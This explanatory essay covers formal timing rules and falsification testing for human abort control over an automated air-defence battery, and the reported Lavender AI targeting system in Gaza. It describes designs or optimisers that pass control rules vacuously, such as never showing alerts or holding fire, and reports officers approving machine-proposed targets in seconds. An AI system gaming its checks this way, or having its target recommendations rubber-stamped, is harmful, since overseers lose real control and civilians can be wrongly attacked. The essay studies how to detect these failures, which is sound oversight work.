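In words, whenever the alert is off, there is no launch during the next 32 seconds. A computer can check this formula as it stands, but an alert is either on or off, so a run that misses the requirement by a tenth of a second gets the same score as one that misses it by half a minute. The optimiser then has nothing to follow. One remedy is to give each alert a stopwatch in the simulator, which starts when the alert appears and returns to zero if it disappears:

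always (launch → stopwatch shows at least 32)

The robustness is the stopwatch reading at launch minus 32, which gives 73.3 − 32 = +41.3 for the slower aircraft and 1.1 − 32 = −30.9 for the faster one. When only one alert is on the screen, the robustness equals the window margin.

Such formulas are worth checking for logical faults before running anything. Dokhanchi and colleagues applied their automatic checks to 87 formal rules about cars, which engineers and university volunteers had written with a graphical tool, and found faults in 19. Five rules were either true of every possible run or true of none, nine contained a redundant part, and five contained a part that made no difference to the verdict. The checks can be slow, though, and one rule took 11 hours.

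### From one run to the next

Suppose the search may vary the aircraft's speed from 200 to 900 metres per second, the distance at which the radar first sees it from 25 to 60 kilometres, and the number of other alerts the operator must deal with first from zero to eight. A simple optimiser changes one or two inputs at a time and keeps the change if the margin falls:

| Run | Speed (m/s) | First seen (km) | Other alerts | Margin (s) |
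|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 40 | 0 | +41.3 |
| 2 | 300 | 50 | 0 | +74.7 |
| 3 | 450 | 40 | 0 | +13.6 |
| 4 | 450 | 30 | 0 | −8.7 |
| 5 | 900 | 25 | 0 | −30.9 |

Run 2 gives the operator more time, so the optimiser discards that change and returns to 40 kilometres. Raising the speed in run 3 cuts the margin to 13.6 seconds. In run 4, the optimiser keeps the higher speed and shortens the detection distance, which produces a counterexample. Ordinary falsification could stop there. If the tester wants to know how low the margin can go, the optimiser continues to run 5, which changes both inputs at once and reaches the limit of the permitted speeds and distances.

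This optimiser would never try the other alerts if changing speed or distance always improved the score more. Bayesian optimisation is less likely to neglect them. *Falsification and Control of CPS using the Language Set* (Abou-Mrad, Khandait and colleagues, 2025) describes how it fits a statistical model to the runs so far. The model gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every untested input, and the optimiser picks the one with the greatest expected improvement. After run 3, it might go back to the first aircraft and add eight other alerts, because no run has included any and so the uncertainty there is large. That run also fails, by 6.7 seconds.

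A sum with four terms doesn't need an optimiser, but one becomes useful when the aircraft can turn and change speed, the radar can lose it, and several aircraft arrive at different times. If the search sets a new speed every 2 seconds of an 80-second approach, it has to choose 41 numbers for one aircraft. *Towards Efficient Input Space Exploration for Falsification* (Prabhu and Savaliya, 2022) simplifies this kind of search by letting the inputs change only during a shorter stretch of the run. The optimiser also chooses when that stretch begins. The resulting counterexamples are easier to debug because less happens in them.

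If the event that triggers a rule never occurs in a run, the run scores plus infinity, which gives the optimiser no guidance on where to search next. Prabhu and Savaliya therefore build the trigger into the input generator. For the port battery, this means every simulated aircraft flies to within 15 kilometres and every test of the abort rule includes an abort.

Before the search starts, Abou-Mrad and colleagues compute an approximation of the set of all signals that satisfy a rule. They then use the distance to parts of this approximation to guide the search. This made falsification up to 100 times faster in their experiments, which used one-dimensional signals. The slow first step depends only on the rule, so a tester could do it once for an abort rule and reuse the result after every software update. But a real battery has many signals, and the speedup might not carry over.

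### Nine alerts and one operator

The run with eight other alerts deserves a closer look, because the aircraft in it is the easy one from run 1. Suppose it is a friendly jet with a faulty transponder. Eight other aircraft appear at the same moment, and their alerts are above the jet's on the screen. The operator works down the list and takes 6 seconds to check each one and let its launch go ahead. This keeps the operator busy for 48 seconds before the 30 seconds for the jet can begin:

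41.3 − 48 = −6.7 seconds

Six other alerts would have left a margin of 5.3 seconds, but a seventh reduces it to just below zero. An enemy who knew this could send seven cheap drones to use up the operator's time.

This run passes the alert rule with a score of +41.3 because the rule applies to each aircraft separately. The required time would have to rise to 80 seconds in this run to match the operator's situation.

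Whether a better display could help depends on how fast the other aircraft fly. If they fly at 200 metres per second, their launches come at second 125. A display that sorts alerts by launch time would put the jet first, and the operator would finish with it at second 40 and with the others at second 88. The operator would then review every aircraft in time, and the jet's margin would again be 41.3 seconds. But if all nine aircraft fly at 300 metres per second, the operator has 78 seconds of work and the last command takes 2 more. That total of 80 seconds exceeds the 73.3-second window, however the display sorts the alerts. The battery would need a second operator, or a button that holds every launch while the operator catches up.

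### Copying a run to find the last abort that works

Comparing copies of a run, as with the airfield battery, shows how late the operator can still abort. For the port battery, the steps are:

1. Run the engagement without an abort, and confirm that the battery launches at second 83.3.
2. Save the simulator's complete state every tenth of a second from the alert onward.
3. Start a copy from each saved state with the same aircraft and the same random numbers, and press the abort button at once.
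4. Let each copy continue past second 83.3, and record whether the interceptor launched.

In run 1, every press up to second 81.3 prevents the launch. The operator would press at second 40, which leaves the same 41.3-second margin as before. But the margin now comes from the simulated launcher's behaviour, so it would shrink if the launcher were slower than its specification.

With the fast aircraft in run 5, pressing the abort button can prevent the launch only until second 9.1, but the alert doesn't appear until second 10. Every copy launches its interceptor. The log of the original run shows an alert, an operator on duty and an abort button, but by the time the operator had a reason to press the button, it could no longer stop the launch.

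Car engineers have measures for this. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) defines the "time to maneuver" as the latest moment at which a particular manoeuvre, such as braking, still avoids a collision. If no moment works, the value is minus infinity. The "time to react" is the latest such moment across several manoeuvres. The port battery may offer several ways to stop, such as aborting one launch or putting all launchers on standby. But taking the latest moment across all of them would overstate how long the operator has, because it assumes that the operator picks the best method without having to think about it.

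Run 1 needs about 730 copies, and it is safer to run them all and keep every result than to search for the last useful press by repeated halving. Halving takes about 10 copies, but it is reliable only if every earlier press also works. Suppose the battery switches from its search radar to its targeting radar to track the aircraft at second 50, and loses any command that arrives during the handover. A tester using halving would try second 46.7, see that the press works, jump to second 65 and never discover the gap.

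Some simulators cannot reproduce a run exactly. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) describes how researchers handled this when testing a self-driving car. To find out whether the car had manoeuvred because of other road users, they removed those road users, ran the scenario ten times and took the most typical path as a reference. Someone testing the battery could likewise run the engagement ten times without an abort. If the battery launches in only seven of those runs, a single run with an abort and no launch is weak evidence that the abort worked.

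A related check could run inside the weapon during use. Baird and Coogan's *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications* describes a filter for control systems that checks at each step whether some sequence of future inputs would still satisfy the rule. If the planned input would rule out every such sequence, the filter makes the smallest change that keeps one possible. On a small test system, this took about a hundredth of a second per one-second step. The port battery could use similar calculations to show the operator how long an abort will still work.

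But Baird and Coogan's guarantee holds only if the system starts in a state from which it can satisfy the rule. Run 5 has no such state if the launch has to go ahead on schedule. The filter also can't press the abort button for the operator. It can change only what the battery does, and the obvious change is to hold fire.

### When the operator's delay is random

Real operators do not always take 30 seconds to respond. The numbers here are invented, like the battery, but suppose that half of all responses take less than 12 seconds and that the delays follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their natural logarithms follow a bell curve, in this case with a standard deviation of 0.6. Most responses are then fairly quick, but about 6 percent take longer than 30 seconds.

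| Run | Time the operator has (s) | Responses that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | About 0.15% |
| 3 | 43.6 | About 1.6% |
| 4 | 21.3 | About 17% |
| 5 | None | 100% |

Run 4 failed when every response took 30 seconds. When response times vary, the operator would abort in time in about five out of six attempts. Run 1 passed with 41 seconds to spare when the response time was fixed, but with varying times about one response in 670 comes too late.

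A lognormal distribution of delays has no maximum, so no alert time can guarantee that the operator will respond in time. The rule has to set a probability instead, for example that at least 99 percent of operators' responses come in time. With these delays, 99 percent of responses take less than 48.5 seconds. Adding 2 seconds for the command gives a required alert time of 50.5 seconds. Run 1 meets this standard and run 3 narrowly misses it. Someone still has to choose the percentage, and a battery that guards a port beside a busy airport may need a higher one. The rule can still require the launcher to stop within 2 seconds every time.

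The search also has to account for how likely each operator delay is. If the optimiser can set the delay freely, it will set it to ten minutes, and every engagement will become a counterexample. The tester can instead draw the delay at random in each run and count the failures, or penalise unlikely delays in the score, as adaptive stress testing does.

Delays may also depend on one another, since an operator who is slow because of exhaustion will probably be slow on the next alert too. A simulator that draws each delay independently would put the chance of three responses in a row taking more than 30 seconds at about 1 in 3,900, making such runs look far rarer than they are.

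### Passing without giving control

A manufacturer could satisfy both rules, even unintentionally, with a battery that gives its operator very little control. An optimiser that tunes the battery to improve its scores could also produce such a design.

The crudest version of the battery never shows an alert. Its operator has no reason to abort, so nobody presses the button and every run satisfies the abort rule. The battery would still break its alert rule, because that rule requires an alert before every launch. If the rule instead required every alert to stay on the screen for at least 32 seconds before a launch, a battery with no alerts would pass that too. Dokhanchi and colleagues warn that a clean result is worrying if most of the runs behind it satisfy a rule vacuously.

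A less obvious failure is a battery that shows every alert but makes the important ones hard to find. The alert for a friendly jet might be on the fourth page of a list, or among alerts for every airliner and flock of birds. The stopwatch runs in both cases, so it would help to start it only when the alert is on the first page and fewer than, say, four others are waiting.

*Performance Analysis of C-V2I-based Automotive Collision Avoidance* (2018) takes a similar precaution with warnings sent to cars. It classifies a collision as "detected too late" if the system sent a warning but the driver had too little time left after starting to react. Its calculation includes the warning's travel time and 0.4 seconds for the car to process it and notify the driver. The same approach would time the battery's alert from when the operator could see it, although this would not establish that the operator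 read it.

The most tempting design fails to defend the port against any fast, low-flying attacker. The battery launches only if the stopwatch has reached 32 and otherwise lets the aircraft through. This design passes the alert rule in every run the optimiser can generate, including run 5, because the battery does not launch when time is short.

The Department of Defense anticipated this in the 2023 directive. Its glossary explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". A set of control rules therefore needs at least one rule about the mission beside it:

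always (hostile aircraft reaches 15 km, nobody has aborted → launch within 1 second)

The simulator records which aircraft are hostile, so it can check this. In run 5, a battery breaks the alert rule if it fires at a hostile aircraft and breaks the mission rule if it holds fire.

Holding fire can still be the right policy on a quiet day, when most fast tracks are false alarms. The mission rule only prevents a manufacturer from adopting that policy without disclosing it. The test report should give both the number of hostile aircraft the battery engaged and the number of engagements in which a working abort was available for long enough. Readers could then easily spot a battery that improves one number by worsening the other.

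### Alerts that flicker

The alert rule is too strict about brief interruptions. Suppose that in run 1 the alert disappears for one second at second 30 and again at second 55, perhaps because the radar briefly loses the aircraft. The stopwatch resets to zero each time. It starts for the last time at second 56 and shows 27.3 seconds at launch, so the run fails by 4.7 seconds, even though the operator could see the alert for a total of 71.3 seconds.

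Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add an operator, C, that sums the time during which a condition holds. They wanted it for rules such as an electrical standard that allows a voltage above a certain level for no more than 1.6 milliseconds in any minute, however the time is divided. Standard signal temporal logic has no operator for such a total. With C, a rule for the battery could be:

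always (launch in exactly 60 seconds → C: alert on for at least 32 of the next 60 seconds)

The rule starts a minute before the launch and works forward because the logic describes future events. In the flickering run, the alert is on for 58 of those 60 seconds, so the run passes with 26 seconds to spare.

The robustness of C is easiest to see in a smaller case. Suppose an alert must be legible for at least three out of five seconds. Each second, a simulator subtracts the minimum contrast for legibility from the alert's contrast, giving +2, −1, +3, +1 and −4. "Always" would take the lowest value, −4, and "eventually" the highest, +3. C takes the third highest, +1, because the rule requires three seconds. If the contrast were lower by less than 1 throughout, the alert would still be legible for three seconds. The robustness value measures only this margin in contrast, so the tester has to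 count spare seconds separately.

Requiring only a total would be too lenient. An alert that flashed on for one second and off for the next would be visible for 30 of the 60 seconds, and slightly longer flashes would bring it above 32, but nobody could read it. The rule should also require one unbroken stretch, perhaps 10 seconds, so that the operator can take in the alert. Chen and colleagues' logical operator can also set an upper limit, by requiring the opposite condition for the rest of the interval. For example, a limit of 5 seconds without an alert is the same as a minimum of 55 seconds with one.

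The choice between the strict rule and the total depends partly on how operators recover from interruptions. The strict rule assumes that an interrupted operator starts again from the beginning, and the total assumes that the operator resumes without losing anything. Real operators probably fall somewhere in between. If the operator in the flickering run needed 5 seconds to reorient after each interruption, they would press the button at second 46, with more than half a minute left. A trial with deliberate interruptions could measure how long operators actually need.

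### Sorting the counterexamples

A long search may return hundreds of failed runs, and it would be a mistake to hand them all to the software team. Some come from errors in the simulator or the operator model, and others would defeat any design:

| Failed run | Margin (s) | What the tester finds | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s, first seen at 20 km | −25.3 | The terrain data include a hill that doesn't exist | Simulator error |
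| 300 m/s, alert flickers twice | −4.7 | Crews in a trial resume where they left off | Wrong operator model |
| 900 m/s, first seen at 25 km | −30.9 | It fails even with instant software and an instant link | Impossible requirement |
| 300 m/s, eight slower aircraft listed first | −6.7 | It passes if the display sorts by launch time | Design fault |

Simulator errors are worth checking first because they are often the easiest to rule out, and if one caused the failure, the later questions no longer matter. A second simulator or a recorded flight along the same route would reveal the missing hill. The tester can then replace the simulated operator's behaviour with measurements from crews and see whether the failure remains.

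The tester can identify an impossible requirement by assuming that the battery's equipment adds no delay. In run 5, even if classification and the abort command take no time, the operator still needs 30 seconds to decide, during which the aircraft travels 27 kilometres. The radar first detected it 25 kilometres away, so it reaches the port before the operator has decided. Launching later or improving the software can't solve this. The port needs a radar with a longer range, or officials have to stop describing the battery as operator-supervised against such aircraft.

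Run 4 looks similar, but it is a design problem that can be fixed at a price, and it should go to the engineers. With perfect equipment, its margin is +3.3 seconds. Even with the existing equipment, the battery could bring the margin up to zero by waiting until the aircraft is 11.1 kilometres away, if the interceptor can still hit it at that distance.

Whether a run counts as impossible depends on what the tester holds fixed. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* excludes collisions that a self-driving car could not have avoided. It counts a collision as avoidable only if both the camera and the laser scanner detected the other road user in at least 90 percent of the last 60 frames (3 seconds). This keeps unavoidable collisions from distorting the results, but it could also hide poor sensors, because collisions with road users they missed would be excluded.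 The battery's tester should report the impossible runs under their own heading, with the radar range and operator delay that make them impossible.

When a rule combines several conditions, Dokhanchi and colleagues' method can help locate the fault by replacing one condition at a time with "true" and rechecking the verdict. Suppose a rule requires both a long enough alert and a prompt response from the launcher. If a failed run passes once the alert condition is set to "true", the alert caused the failure. If the run still fails whichever condition the tester replaces, both need attention.

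Sorting failures can't catch every wrong assumption about people. Someone examining the search's counterexamples can discover that the simulated operator is too slow, but if it is too quick, the runs pass and nobody has a reason to look at them. The tester should therefore repeat some of the passing runs, especially those with small margins, with real crews.

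## Target review in seconds: a deadline met without judgment

Real crews can also pass a timing test without giving the target much thought. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that they spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a computer system called Lavender proposed for attack in Gaza. The Israeli military denies that it uses AI to identify militants. If the officers are right, a person approved every target on time but did little to check the system's choices.

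### The Lavender reports

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) relies on the accounts of six unnamed officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. Fortune (2024) pointed out the next day that these accounts were unverified.

According to these officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, about 37,000 at the peak. Two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred by hand and found that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the lists for general use.

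After that, the officers said, they only had to check that a suspected junior militant was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. They could tell by listening to the target's voice. A senior officer, B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target, reviewed dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". A strike still depended on a separate examination of the expected harm to civilians.

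If the 10 percent error rate had held for all 37,000 people, the system would have wrongly marked about 3,700. The true figure could well be higher. The officers said the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets, which would normally raise the error rate above the original sample's.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says in its published reply to The Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts who is one. It describes the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm. It also denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

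Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds the two accounts at least partly compatible. The military describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they did, and someone could record a 20-second voice check as an independent examination. But the accounts contradict each other on whether software marked people as targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully check the claims unless the military opens its systems to outsiders. Logs of how long analysts kept each file open and which evidence they looked at would settle much of the dispute.

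### Why a minimum time would not have helped

A timed rule for this kind of review could be:

always (target approved → its file has been open for at least W seconds)

With W set to 20 seconds, B.'s work would pass if each check took the full time. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed in 2026 that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the requirement, and urgent defences would be exempt. The group argues that an operator without a few seconds to process the information can become a rubber stamp. By the officers' account, this can happen even with 20 seconds. Raising W to five minutes might only make operators wait longer before approving a target.

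The airfield operator ran out of time because the battery would launch unless she stopped it. The Israeli officers, by contrast, had to approve each target, so no strike would go ahead while they were deciding. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 60 targets would take only 20 minutes of a working day. B. blamed the short reviews on constant pressure from superiors to produce more targets.

Reviewing all 37,000 people for half an hour each would have taken 18,500 hours, or ten 40-hour weeks for 46 analysts. That is a large but feasible effort for an army. One officer defended the shortcut by saying that a junior militant wasn't worth the manpower. Some steps were urgent because the army wanted to strike when a target had just come home, but analysts could have decided days earlier whether he belonged to Hamas.

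### The hearing in Washington

On 16 September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a hearing on military AI held by the US House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm. She also said that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. She gave Ukraine as an example of the pressure, saying that AI had shortened decisions there from hours to minutes.

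This expert testimony does not establish how often reviewers miss a wrong recommendation. The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, and none representing the Pentagon or a manufacturer. The commission also placed the Lavender article on the record, but doing so does not confirm the article's allegations.

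The Pentagon has confirmed that it wants to speed up targeting. Its 2023 AI strategy names "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal. US Central Command says humans make the final decisions on strikes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*. Mysyshyn argued that a person can make the final decision and still have little control.

US weapons policy largely does not cover such cases, because Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons, while tools like Lavender only propose targets. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

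### Experiments on time, workload and machine advice

Psychologists call excessive reliance on a machine's advice *automation bias*. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is distrusting good advice because it comes from a machine. An approval log doesn't show whether an operator made either error or used sound judgment, but an experimenter who knows the right answers can tell.

Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, studied both workload and machine advice with the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that controllers can redirect in flight. In a simulation she ran with Stephanie Guerlain, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and reassigned them to urgent targets. With 16 missiles, they performed significantly worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Performance tended to drop once people were busy more than about 70 percent of the time. A workload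 limit based on this figure would flag an overloaded missile controller but not an officer who spends 20 minutes a day on voice checks.

Early tests of a simple retargeting aid revealed a potential for automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve controllers' performance. In a later experiment on planning before launch, Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, had people match missiles to missions using an automated planner. They expected time pressure to make people rely on the planner, and participants did use it significantly more often, but how they solved the problem did not change to a statistically significant degree. Using a tool more often is therefore weak evidence that people have stopped thinking, although the experiment could have missed a small change.

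Civilians' reactions to AI advice varied with how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer and could change it after receiving a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. A control group got no suggestion. Descriptions of the adviser's testing and training gave participants reason for high or low confidence in the adviser. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

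A short introductory course could therefore make reviewers more deferential than no course, though the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone. The study's design is also useful for weapon tests because it records an answer before the advice arrives. If a reviewer correctly rejects a target and then accepts it on the machine's advice, testers can tell that the advice caused the error, which they could not do from the final approval alone.

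Surveys of the public are weak evidence of how officers would act in war. Samotin (2026) notes that evidence on how militaries interact with AI is still limited, and compares 236 West Point cadets with another sample in a survey experiment. This can show whether people in military training respond differently to AI advice, but the cadets were not approving real strikes. Expertise may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interface design can contribute to this bias even in highly trained pilots.

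### Planting wrong recommendations

The most direct way to test a review is to plant wrong recommendations among the real ones and count how many the reviewers reject. Airport security tests its screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags.

Suppose that a tester prepares 1,000 target files, 100 of them wrong, to match the error rate the officers reported. Of the wrong files, 20 concern women. The last row gives an invented result for a more thorough review:

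| Review | Wrong files approved | Correct files approved | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Check that the target is a man | 80 | 900 | 8.2% |
| More thorough review | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

The tester has to count the correct files that reviewers reject (45 in the last row) because a reviewer who rejected every file would catch every error.

Repeating the test with different time limits would show whether time is the problem. If reviewers catch 20 wrong files in 20 seconds and 60 in five minutes, a longer minimum review time is worth having. If they still catch only 20, either the file doesn't contain the evidence they need or nobody has asked them to look for it. By the officers' account, more time would have changed little, since listening longer to a man's voice doesn't reveal whether he belongs to Hamas.

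The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. The officers described Lavender marking police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A tester could build files of each kind. Otherwise, reviewers might do well by catching obvious mistakes that the software rarely makes.

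Reviewers will probably look harder if they know that a tenth of the files contain planted errors, so the errors should be rare, which makes the test long. To show with 95 percent confidence that reviewers catch at least 95 percent of planted errors, a tester needs them to catch 59 out of 59. With one planted error in every 200 files, they would have to review 11,800 files, which takes about 66 hours at 20 seconds per file.

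Planting false targets during a war is dangerous because an undetected one could get somebody killed. Using archived cases in an exercise is safer. If a military plants errors in live work, it needs a separate block that stops the planted files before anyone can act on them, and it has to test that block first.

### What else a time limit leaves out

A reviewer can catch a planted error by luck or habit, so understanding needs its own test. The tester can blank the screen partway through a review and ask what the evidence is, where it came from and what would change the reviewer's mind. The answers matter more than how quickly the reviewer clicks, just as drivers who took back control of a car quickly did not always drive well. CSET recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system, because misunderstanding its capabilities and limits contributes significantly to harm.

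*Reliable information* is harder for the reviewer to test, because a file based on wrong phone data may look perfect, and a careful reviewer will then approve it. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. To measure such errors, auditors would have to check a random sample against other sources. The second-source check in Representative Beyer's bill would do something similar for each target.

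One kind of bad information does come within reach of a timed rule. The officers said that strikes sometimes hit a home when the target was not there, because nobody had verified his location in real time. A rule could require fresh information:

always (strike → someone has confirmed the target's location within the last T minutes)

This would stop an attack based on an old location, but it would not protect the man's family or show that he was a militant.

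*Authority to refuse* is partly easy to test, since a tester can reject a target and see whether the strike stops. It is harder to test whether operators are willing to refuse. The officers said the army essentially asked them to treat Lavender's decision as an order. A tester could give two groups the same planted errors, tell one that a superior wants more targets by evening, and compare how many errors each group catches. An exercise can't fully reproduce an operator's fear of damaging their career or anger at having just lost a friend, so a good result would still be uncertain. Records of real refusals, and of what happened to those who refused, would help.

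*Workload* is the easiest of these to test, because a tester can vary the number of files, the length of the shift and the other duties, as Cummings varied the number of missiles.

Experiments cannot determine who is responsible for an error. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) raises the concern that a computer may weaken its user's sense of responsibility. A tester could ask reviewers whom they consider responsible for an error, but their answers would measure only that sense. Whether a person is in fact responsible depends on standards such as those in *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023), which include the knowledge and capability to make a decision and the ability to foresee its consequences. A log can show who approved a target and which evidence that person opened. If the reviewer never saw the underlying intelligence, much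 of the responsibility probably belongs to whoever designed the procedure.

### Control during the attack or command before it

People who think a 20-second approval can be worthless disagree about what should replace it. Some want a person to understand the situation as it develops during the attack and still be able to stop the weapon. Others would have people make most of the judgments before activation, when they have time to think.

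The best argument for human control during an attack is that the facts change. An operator can't weigh the harm to a bus full of passengers, for example, before knowing that the bus will be there. Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), given to an Irish parliamentary committee, argues that deciding whether civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage takes human judgment, especially in complex situations that change quickly.

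Devitt replies that deliberate reasoning can't be accelerated. Training can speed up a practised reaction, but a person with seconds to respond will act on habit, whatever the policy calls it. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients record what treatment they want if they later can't decide for themselves. Responsible officers would first work with the weapon in trials and simulations, slowing down a fast system to examine each of its decisions. They would then decide what the weapon may do, with expert advice and without time pressure. After an incident, investigators could compare the weapon's actions with the directive.

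*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues from military practice that the human role moves from control to command as machines become more capable. Many Western armies use *mission command*, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to carry it out. The paper calls "meaningful human control" too restrictive because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage them in detail.

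Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, reads US policy in a similar way. She takes the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment" to mean that people remain responsible but need not have direct control at every moment, and that militaries can exercise judgment through testing, training and doctrine. She adds that a person in the loop can make matters worse. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. B. made the point more harshly when he said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

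Defenders of control during the attack can answer that the catapult is an unusually favourable example. Engineers know what a good launch looks like and can test thousands of them, whereas people disagree about who counts as a militant. A human subordinate under mission command can also notice that an order no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" when they ask whether machines can meet several principles of mission command. Unlike a patient's advance directive, which binds the patient who wrote it, a weapon's directive can lead to the deaths of people who had no say in it.

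The Lavender reports also pose a problem for those who trust advance judgment. According to the officers, the army did decide in advance when it checked a sample, accepted an error rate of about 10 percent and authorised a whole category of targets. The 20-second reviews that followed were cursory partly because the army treated the important question as settled. Devitt could reply that her proposal is very different, since a directive would require people who answer for the system's use and confidence that it can identify legitimate targets. That is a fair reply, but it means advance judgment needs testing as much as an operator's reaction does.

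Some of those tests are possible. Evaluators could give commanders draft authorisations with planted flaws, such as a sample too small to support the claimed accuracy, and see whether they notice. An authorisation should also lapse when its basis changes:

always (score threshold or data source changes → no strike on newly marked targets until a commander renews the authorisation)

According to the officers, the army lowered the threshold on some days, which would have broken this rule unless a commander had renewed the authorisation each time.

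Relying on advance judgment is easiest to justify for a weapon that intercepts missiles over open sea, where operators have little time to think and few bystanders can appear. An abort window matters less there, although it is still useful if the radar fails. Relying on advance judgment is hard to justify for an attack on a man at home with his family, because analysts can take days to establish who he is, and somebody still has to check shortly before the strike who else is in the house.
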